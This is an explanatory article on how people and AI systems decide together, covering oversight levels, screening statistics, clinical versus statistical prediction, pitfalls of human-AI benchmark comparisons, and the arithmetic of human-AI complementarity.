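# People and AI deciding together: complementarity, reliance on AI advice, and accountability

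## What a joint decision is and how its quality is measured

A joint decision is one to which both a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system contribute, regardless of which makes the final choice. Doctors make joint decisions when they read a scan that a program has marked, as do lenders when they judge an application alongside a computed risk score. Research on joint decisions comes from psychology, computer science, medicine and law. Much of it measures how well the person and the system perform together. The rest is about whether the person is still deciding anything and who is accountable for mistakes.

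In a typical case, a radiologist screening for breast cancer reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, with an AI score for the whole examination and marks where the system found something suspicious. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read examinations once without the AI output and once with it, six weeks apart, and rated each from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). The human side of a joint decision can also include several people. In this study, a second reader worked without knowing the first reader's opinion, and two radiologists discussed the case if either reader saw an abnormality.

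Four parties are involved in the outcome: the developer, who trained the system; the institution, here a hospital or screening programme, which bought it and decided how its output is displayed; the user, who is the radiologist; and the person affected, who is the woman who will live with a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. Some of the choices that shape the decision are made before the radiologist sees any image. A system of this kind produces a number, and someone must set the threshold above which the number becomes a flag. In an experiment with X-rays of dogs, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used a threshold of 0.6, the same one already in use at Mars, the pet healthcare company whose radiologists took part. A lower threshold would have produced more flags, both true and false.

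### Degrees of human involvement

The radiologist in this case may ignore the flag, but other arrangements give the person less discretion. The *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators, issued it on 25 May 2026 as a set of non-binding tools for supervisors, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). The definitions below follow a Mondaq bulletin on the toolkit; the screening examples are illustrations.

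| Degree | When the system's output takes effect | Example from screening |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The system cannot act alone; the person uses its output or not, at their discretion | The radiologist sees the marks and writes the report |
| Human in the loop | The system acts only if a person approves | The system prepares a recall letter and sends it once the radiologist agrees |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person disapproves | The system files low-scoring examinations as normal unless a radiologist objects |
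| Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement | The system files low-scoring examinations as normal and no radiologist looks at them |

In-the-loop and on-the-loop systems differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the radiologist is busy or distracted, an in-the-loop system waits, while an on-the-loop system goes ahead. When the human is out of the loop, there is no joint decision on the individual case, although people still chose the system and its threshold.

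IOSCO treats the degree of human oversight as one of three factors in an AI system's risk, along with the system's complexity and the harm a failure could do to clients and markets. The concern is whether a person would notice a fault and correct it in time. But the four degrees of oversight describe formal powers, which a person may have and not use. A radiologist in control who accepts every flag adds no more to the result than an on-the-loop supervisor who never looks. IOSCO also warns that human overseers are prone to automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. An institution therefore has to count results to learn how good its decisions are, because knowing who has the last word tells it little about their quality.

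### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and base rate

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a decision-maker is right. It does not distinguish missed illnesses from false alarms, so medical researchers split it into sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of people in the tested group who are ill, so it describes the group rather than the test.

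Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 10 of them are ill, a base rate of 1%. The system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No flag | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flags are right, about 8%. A radiologist who took "90% sensitivity" to mean that a flag is 90% likely to be cancer would overstate the risk about elevenfold. The false alarms come from the sheer number of healthy people: a tenth of 990 is far more than nine tenths of 10. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, then

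$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, the same system would flag 90 ill and 90 healthy people, and half of its flags would be right.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the base rate is low. The system in the table is right 900 times in 1,000. A program that never flagged anyone would be right 990 times but would miss every case of illness. The base rate was also low in the dog X-rays. Only 91 of 1,320 possible findings (33 for each of 40 images) were present, so a blank form would have been about 93% accurate.

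These numbers also depend on how researchers choose the cases and the right answers. Researchers often add cases of disease to their samples because a realistic sample would contain too few to study. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for instance, used mammograms from 220 women. The share of correct flags in such a sample will be higher than in ordinary screening. The right answer used for scoring is sometimes itself a human opinion. Fogliato and colleagues measured accuracy against the judgments of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had seen it. Those radiologists agreed only weakly with one another.

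Researchers can compute all these measures for the person alone, for the AI system alone, and for the two together as one decision-maker. Complementarity occurs when the two together perform better than either one alone.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Comparisons of people with formulas are older than AI. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and counted the favourable ones. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports how this tally compared with the predictions of prison psychiatrists. The tally was right 86% of the time when it classed a man as unlikely to violate parole, and 51% of the time when it classed him as likely to do so. One psychiatrist was right 85% and 30% of the time on the same two predictions,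 and another 80% and 51%. The tally also gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked only whether a clinician weighing a fixed body of data informally, or a rule based on past rates, better predicts which of a few possible outcomes will occur. In almost every comparison, the rule did at least as well. Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported on 136 studies. The formula did clearly better in 64, the clinicians did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. In most of these studies the clinicians had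 more information than the formula, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain their worse results.

Recht argues that the method of scoring nearly guarantees this outcome. Take all the people who have the same recorded data *x*. A rule that sees only *x* must make the same prediction *p* for each of them. Let *q* be the fraction of this group for whom the event occurs, and let *S(p, y)* be the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). The group's average score is

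$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

The best *p* then depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is *q*. Whoever knows the past rates will do best on average if the future resembles the past.

Meehl recognized that an observer can sometimes beat a statistical table by knowing something the table omits. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week, so an observer who sees the cast can make a better prediction. Meehl argued that someone should then count how often the observer's exceptions turn out to be right. Recht accepts the logic but objects to making the average the only standard, because a patient cares about their own case and a doctor may weigh benefits that the score omits. Grove and Meehl answered a version of this complaint by arguing that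 a patient facing a risky operation wants to know how often it works, and would not be content to hear that every patient is unique. Their answer is convincing for prediction, but it does not settle which outcomes should count. Meehl himself never proposed doing without clinicians, and he thought they were indispensable for open-ended questions.

Grove and Meehl also argued that professionals cannot simply "use both" methods when the two disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so someone has to decide which prediction to follow. The same applies to any yes-or-no decision made with AI advice. The pair's results differ from those of the AI alone only when the person departs from the advice, so only those cases can make the pair more or less accurate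 than the AI.

Six years after Meehl's book, Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described people and computers as partners with different jobs. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines would do the routine work. Licklider had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, though he admitted this was a sample of one. He also left very improbable situations to people, and Professor Glotz's broken leg is an example of such a situation. He expected computers to have only a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching, but the mammography system has a larger role than that.

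Licklider expected the partnership to end eventually, when machines would outdo the human brain at most tasks. Before then he foresaw a "fairly long interim" of perhaps 15 years, or 10, or 500. He also did not count every combination of people and machines as a partnership. He observed that some systems had been meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short, and that their operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. A radiologist whose only task is to catch a program's errors is more like those operators than like a partner in Licklider's sense.

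### Advice before or after judgement

A person may see the AI's answer before forming a view of the case or only afterwards. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* sets out radiologists' names for the options. With AI as second reader, the radiologist reads the images alone and then reviews them with the AI results. With AI as concurrent reader, the radiologist sees the results while reading the images. With AI as first reader, the system picks out candidates and the radiologist examines those.

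Experimenters often prefer to show the advice after participants have given their own answer. In the judge-advisor design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses, participants make a first prediction, see the AI's prediction, and then make a final one. The first prediction records what the participant thought unaided, so researchers can see whether the advice changed it. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether a participant who agreed with the AI had followed its advice or reached the same answer independently.

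The order can also change the decision itself. Fogliato and colleagues assigned 19 veterinary radiologists to one of two workflows. One group saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other had to enter a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's findings. The researchers expected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one learns first, and found it in both groups. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings at the start agreed with them more, whether the findings were right or wrong. Those who diagnosed first rarely revised their diagnosis. Seeing the AI's findings at the start brought only a marginal gain, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its errors. The anchoring effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

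The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 19 participants, all from one company. It is also unclear which workflow takes longer. Fogliato and colleagues found that the two took about the same time. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans, found that reading time rose when radiologists used the AI after their own reading and fell when they used it during the reading. In the two studies that compared these arrangements directly, sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when the AI came second.

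### Accuracy, agency and accountability

Designers sometimes withhold AI advice for a reason unrelated to error rates. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, mentions systems that do not reveal the model's prediction, in part to preserve human agency. Agency is a person's capacity to form their own judgement on a case and have it count in the outcome. It can shrink even when accuracy holds steady or rises. For example, a radiologist who accepts every flag from an excellent system will get excellent results while exercising almost no agency.

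*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) shows that accuracy and agency can diverge. Participants could decline to answer, and AI advice reduced the rate at which they did so from 0.35 to 0.01 without money at stake, and from 0.39 to 0.07 with it. Among people who had the advice, payment improved accuracy by making them more willing to override it, but it did not restore their willingness to suspend judgement to the level seen without advice. Declining to answer is only one part of agency, but it is important in medicine, where a doctor who admits to being unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

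Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. It applies to people and institutions, and it can apply even where agency is missing. A radiologist who signs a report must answer for it even if their workload left no time to form a view. Agency can also be present without accountability. A radiologist may carefully weigh an AI system's flag, reject it for good reasons and be right, but if the hospital keeps no record of what the system displayed or why the radiologist disagreed, nobody there can explain the decision to a patient who later asks.

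## Why contests between AI and people on narrow tasks mislead

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a test, and researchers use it as the mark for an AI system to pass. When a system passes it, people often conclude that AI is now more intelligent than they are, or that it can do the job. A score alone supports neither conclusion. Anyone who draws one is also assuming the following:

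- The test measures the ability in its name.
- The people who took it are a fair sample of those who do the work.
- Both sides had the same information, tools and time.
- The test resembles the work.
- Whoever has the higher average also does better on each case.

Each assumption can be false even when the AI is excellent. Even if a system's high score is valid and the system is more accurate than any doctor in a hospital, the contest does not show how well those doctors decide with its advice.

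### What the score measures

In 2024 *Nature* covered a Stanford University report on AI under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the headline as the title of her reply. She pointed out that a system can beat people on a test named after the general ability it was meant to measure, such as reading comprehension, without being better at that ability. The test questions, or similar ones, may have been in the system's training data. The system may also have found a shortcut. One program for spotting skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of malignant growths more often did. And a test score that correlates with real-world ability in people may not do so in an AI.

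Shortcuts can come from the way people write a test. Ernest Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, describes a set of sentence pairs called SNLI. Its makers gave online workers a sentence and asked them to write a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Workers often wrote the contradiction by adding a negation, so programs could classify the pairs fairly accurately from the second sentence alone.

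Davis also argues that exams for people leave out abilities that all people have. Medical licensing exams don't test for common sense or give candidates credit for recognizing the limits of their own knowledge. A person who passes probably has these abilities anyway, so a pass supports a broader conclusion about a person than about an AI. Davis's examples are failures of much older systems, and many are out of date, but his argument rests on what the exams omit. A newer system may well have the missing abilities, but someone still has to test for them separately.

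The answer key can also mislead. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and put them to 117 people. On average, the participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they matched the key only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The key classed "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, while participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A system that matched this key 90% of the time would count as far above human level, even though it had only agreed with whoever wrote the key. Ying and colleagues picked these benchmarks because they involve subjective judgement, so the 69.7% average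 does not apply to mathematics or other fields with provable answers.

They also distinguish human-level AI, which is as accurate as people, from human-like AI, which makes similar mistakes and is unsure about similar things. A system can be human-level without being human-like. When people and AI decide together, people can more easily predict a human-like AI, but they are better placed to correct one whose mistakes differ from their own.

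### Who the people were

*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI researchers obtain human scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the faults that the first paper found: small samples or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and unreported statistical uncertainty. These faults can change the result of a contest. If five graduate students average 70%, another five might have averaged 60% or 80%, so a model that scores 75% is neither clearly above nor clearly below "human level".

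One remedy is for developers to disclose how they made the human comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also asks what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human comparison, the developer should explain why.

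Romero and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, which is to stop using whichever group took the test as the mark and use the whole world's population instead. They rate each test question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, knowledge and reasoning, and place it on a logarithmic scale of difficulty. If *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale, the level is

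$$L = -\log_B p$$

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. A system's level then means the same thing on every benchmark.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use large language models (LLMs) to estimate *p*. They start from published results of five sets of tests, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. The LLM receives a question, the success rate of the people who answered it and a description of that group. It then estimates the success rate for the world, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language.

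To check the method, they gave LLMs a subgroup's results and asked them to estimate the full sample's, which were already known. On ICAR, an open collection of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The subgroups' unadjusted TIMSS results correlated with the full sample's at about 0.83, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 for the LLMs' estimates, so the adjustment seems to have made the results less accurate. Estimating results for all of humanity from a school sample is a larger extrapolation than any tested in this check.

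The scales were also uneven. The best-fitting base was about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. A base near 1 means that people fail questions rated hard barely more often than questions rated easy, so the comprehension ratings do not yet track difficulty for people. Better data could fix this, but the world's population would still be the wrong comparison for many jobs. Most people cannot read a mammogram at all, so a system could outperform 99% of humanity and still be worse than every radiologist in the clinic.

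### Performance and competence

Test conditions can also hide what people know, even when testers have chosen the right people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses this with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain an ability, while performance is what the system does when asked to show that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

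Psychologists rely on the distinction when they compare minds. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which shows that they know something about gravity even though they are clumsy and drop their toys. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

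Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons between people and machines fairer, and he takes each from an experiment on image recognition:

- *Give the machine human limits.* Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several programs, fooling them required changes that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog.
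- *Give people the machine's limits.* Programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or some other object. They had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- *Give each side a task that suits it.* People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but experimenters had selected the patches for people. On patches selected for programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed too.

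Apparent differences between people and AI shrank in all three experiments, but another difference remained. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither limited visual acuity nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the gap. Today's systems are of a different kind, so the example is now useful for its method.

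An AI or a doctor may have failed a test because of the format, the permitted answers or the memory available, rather than because of a lack of competence. Equal scores do not establish equal competence either, because the two may have reached their answers in different ways. Someone who excuses an AI's failures as artefacts of the test therefore has to consider the same excuse for people, and vice versa.

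This helps only so far with practical decisions, because a patient depends on how the doctor or the system performs on the day. If doctors are tired and hurried at work, a test of rested doctors will overstate how well they do. A test for choosing between doctors and a system is fair only if it matches working conditions, whereas a psychologist interested in competence would try to remove every obstacle.

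### Information, tools and time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), shows how much the conditions of a contest matter. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The person or AI making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file answers each request, and another grades the final diagnosis. Each visit and test adds to a running cost.

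Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a single LLM play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one selects tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the panel's work. In the results below, MAI-DxO used OpenAI's o3 model.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
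| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues report that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as generalist physicians. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, so in practice they might have referred many of these patients to a specialist. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They had good reason, since the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But the ban also kept the physicians from looking up unfamiliar diseases, as doctors normally do, while an LLM could still use what it had learned from medical texts. Each physician worked alone, whereas the most accurate version of MAI-DxO ran several panels on the same case and used a further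 panel to choose among their answers. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team.

Other features of the study were fairer than they might appear. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases used to score the system, but AI systems did better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers do not explain the result. In-house physicians regraded a sample of diagnoses and largely agreed with the automatic grader. The most accurate physician scored 41%, while GPT-4o, an older model, scored 49.3% without the panel.

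The lead is therefore large. Most of it might remain if the physicians had their usual aids, but nobody knows how much would. The study shows that the system diagnoses rare and difficult diseases far better than generalists who work alone without references. It did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it doesn't show how well they would perform together.

Test conditions matter just as much for the AI. A model takes a test through a harness, the software that controls what information it receives at each step, how much of its earlier work it keeps and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for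 every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

The software around the model, called its harness, accounted for a gap of 37 points. In Firestone's terms, the lower score may reflect a limit on performance that hid the model's competence. The second harness could also explain part of the higher score. The foundation treats the standard harness as the like-for-like comparison, which makes sense for ranking models. A hospital or bank that wants to predict its own results would need a score from the harness it will use. Comparisons with people have the same difficulty, because somebody must decide whether the people may take notes.

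### The test and the work, the average and the case

Microsoft's exercises included no healthy people or patients with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. That rate matters a great deal in a GP surgery where few patients have a serious disease, because most diagnoses of serious disease there can be false. Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that a practical system would have to weigh each test's risk, discomfort, waiting time for results and availability at the local hospital.

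Even a test that matches today's job exactly may not predict what happens once AI is introduced. Davis observes that new technology often transforms a process instead of taking over a worker's tasks one by one. A clinic with a strong diagnostic system might order different tests, see different patients and give its doctors different duties, so neither the doctors' scores on the old tasks nor the system's would reflect how the clinic now works.

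Averages hide which cases each side gets right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. The share of cases in which at least one of them is right must lie in this range:

$$\max(a,h) \;\le\; \text{share with at least one right} \;\le\; \min(1,\,a+h)$$

An AI might diagnose 80% of cases correctly and a physician 20%. If the physician is right only where the AI is also right, at least one of them has the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, and the physician's answers add nothing. If the physician is right exactly where the AI is wrong, one of them is right in every case. A contest produces the same two scores in both situations, so it cannot show whether the physician has something to contribute. Even when the physician does, the pair outperforms the AI alone only if someone can tell which answer to follow.

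An average also treats all mistakes alike. Davis warned that an AI's rare mistakes can be bizarre by human standards, and that controlled tests may miss them because they are rare. A system that makes fewer errors than a doctor could do more harm if its errors were worse, or less harm than its error rate suggests if they were milder. Only a test that records how severe the mistakes are can show which is the case.

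### Studies of outdated models

Contests can also make AI look worse than it is. A study may test an old or cheap model with its best features switched off, then report that "AI" cannot do something. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 academic papers that tested LLMs in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score.

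The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

The models were behind on every assumption about when they were tested, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

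The larger fault may be in how researchers describe their results. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. To illustrate what such settings could do, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that nine downgrades could lower one model's score on a set of software problems from 80.8% to about 10%. This figure is rough, because they had to estimate the effects of six downgrades, and the three they measured also involved a change of model.

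Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative findings had used the oldest models and did not find that pattern. They did not repeat any study with a newer model, and they caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A finding about an old model may still hold for a new one, but researchers have to test whether it does. The same applies to experiments on people who use AI advice, which are more prone to relying on outdated models because companies release new ones while researchers are recruiting participants.

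### Evaluating the pair

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose that AI research should mainly ask how much better people can do something with a system than without it. They argue that developers build towards whatever benchmarks reward, so contests with people encourage systems that replace workers over systems that make them more productive. Solo tests also give little credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or adapting to a partner's expertise. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who showed that maximizing an AI's own accuracy can worsen the team's results, because people struggle to predict when a complex system will be wrong. Safety testers already accept part of this reasoning. When they check whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, they are studying a person with an AI, and a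 test of the model alone could greatly understate the danger.

The economic part of this argument is the weakest because it assumes that benchmarks strongly influence which products companies build, and Kulveit and colleagues note that economists' models seldom examine benchmarks. But the case for testing people and AI together doesn't depend on that assumption. If doctors will use a system as an adviser, patients' care will depend on decisions the doctor and system make together, which a test of the system alone doesn't measure.

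One objection to testing AI with people is that it is slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions, because it requires ethical approval, recruitment and payment. Kulveit and colleagues answer that only some evaluations need people. Cheap tests of the model alone would screen for basic capability, simulated users would help developers compare designs, and real participants would come in when a system is close to deployment. Shared platforms and crowdsourcing could reduce the cost further.

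Simulated users are the weak point in this answer. Kulveit and colleagues concede that LLMs playing users probably show too little bias, fatigue and emotion. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine, is one of the main ways a human-AI pair can fail, so a simulated doctor without it could make a dangerous design look safe. The researchers therefore reserve simulation for early screening.

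Some other critics object to the proposal's scope, saying that how people use software is a subject for human-computer interaction, which already has suitable methods. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these methods rely on questionnaires, trained observers and participants who think aloud, none of which would work for a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. Researchers would need to extract equivalent measures from records of use and show that they are valid, which nobody has yet done at that scale.

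Judging every kind of collaboration by one framework may also be too ambitious. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and would choose measures to fit each arrangement. Where an AI recommends and a person decides, they would look at whether the person overrides the recommendations they should and keeps a sense of control. Where the AI decides and a person supervises, they would measure how many errors the person catches and how long their attention lasts. People also vary in their skill with AI, which makes results noisy, so researchers would have to measure that skill too.

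The proposed first trial would give software developers real problems from public code projects. One group would work alone, a second would work with an AI in real time, and a third would hand work back and forth with it. In a fourth condition the AI would work alone, because without that comparison researchers couldn't tell whether people improved on the AI's results or made them worse. Researchers would record how many problems each group or system solved, how long they took, and how often people were right to accept or override a suggestion. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the trial to see whether the developers had learned anything.

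### When a system will act alone

Testing an AI system alone is right when it will act without a person. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which need to pass tests on their own. They add that even these cars share the road with human drivers, that people monitor the fleet, and that in some models a driver must take over when the system reaches its limits. In those models, the handover also needs testing.

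In breast screening, testing the AI alone makes sense if no human will read the low-scoring examinations, because patients then face the system's own error rate. A good contest would use ordinary screening examinations, nearly all from healthy women, and run the software with the settings the programme intends to use. It would count missed cancers separately from false alarms. It should also compare the software with the human procedure it would replace. If two radiologists now read every examination and discuss the doubtful ones, beating a single radiologist would not be enough, because the software has to match the whole procedure.

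## When a person and an AI together outperform both

Augmentation means that a person does better with an AI system than without it. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, requires the pair to beat the AI alone as well. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge for legal reasons may only need to know whether the system improves the doctor's decisions. If the hospital could let the system decide alone, accuracy is a reason to keep the doctor only if the two together do better than the system.

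Augmentation is much easier to achieve than complementarity. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people who are less accurate than an AI can improve by following its advice every time. The pair is then only as accurate as the AI alone.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define complementarity in terms of loss, which measures how far decisions are from the right answers. Loss could be the share of diagnoses that are wrong, or the average error in dollars when someone values houses. If *L* is the average loss over the same set of cases, complementarity requires

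$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

Complementarity is a relative standard, so a bad pair can meet it. If a person is right in 30% of cases and an AI in 35%, a pair that is right in 40% achieves complementarity but is still too inaccurate to use in a clinic. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise this objection and two others in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Researchers can calculate complementarity only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. And a gain across all patients can hide a loss for one group.

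### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The doctor is right 80 times and the AI 85 times. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Errors mostly differ | Errors mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 77 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Score if the pair always picks the right side | 95 | 88 |
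| Correct picks needed to match the AI | 15 of 25 (60%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

The pair's score depends on the cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. The first column has 25 of these cases. The pair starts with the 70 cases that both got right and needs 15 more to match the AI's 85, so it must pick the right side in 60% of the disagreements. In the second column, the doctor and the AI are as accurate as before, but more of their mistakes fall on the same cases. The most the pair can get right drops from 95 to 88, and it must now pick the right side in 73% of the disagreements to match the AI.

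If *h* is the number of cases that only the person gets right and *m* the number that only the AI gets right, the pair achieves complementarity when the share of disagreements it resolves correctly, *q*, satisfies

$$q > \frac{\max(h, m)}{h + m}$$

The same condition is easier to picture as a count of overrides. The AI alone gets 85 cases right. The pair gains a correct answer each time the doctor rightly overrides the AI and loses one each time the doctor wrongly overrides it. If the doctor overrides the AI six times and is right in four of them, the pair gets 87 cases right. That is more than either gets alone, even though the doctor missed six of the AI's ten correctable errors.

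Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair keeps any answer on which the two agree, there is complementarity exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. A doctor who overrode the AI at random would miss that threshold, being right in only 10 of 25 disagreements (40%) in the first column and 3 of 11 (27%) in the second, so the doctor needs some way of telling which disagreements are the AI's mistakes.

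Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the advice of a real or simulated AI and then made a final decision. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their own answer after the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | Overrides that were right |
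|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The pair beat both members in the last three tasks, which are the ones where most overrides were right and the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues suggest that the other four show a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit this explanation poorly, because the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements in those four tasks. Too many of these overrides came when the AI was right.

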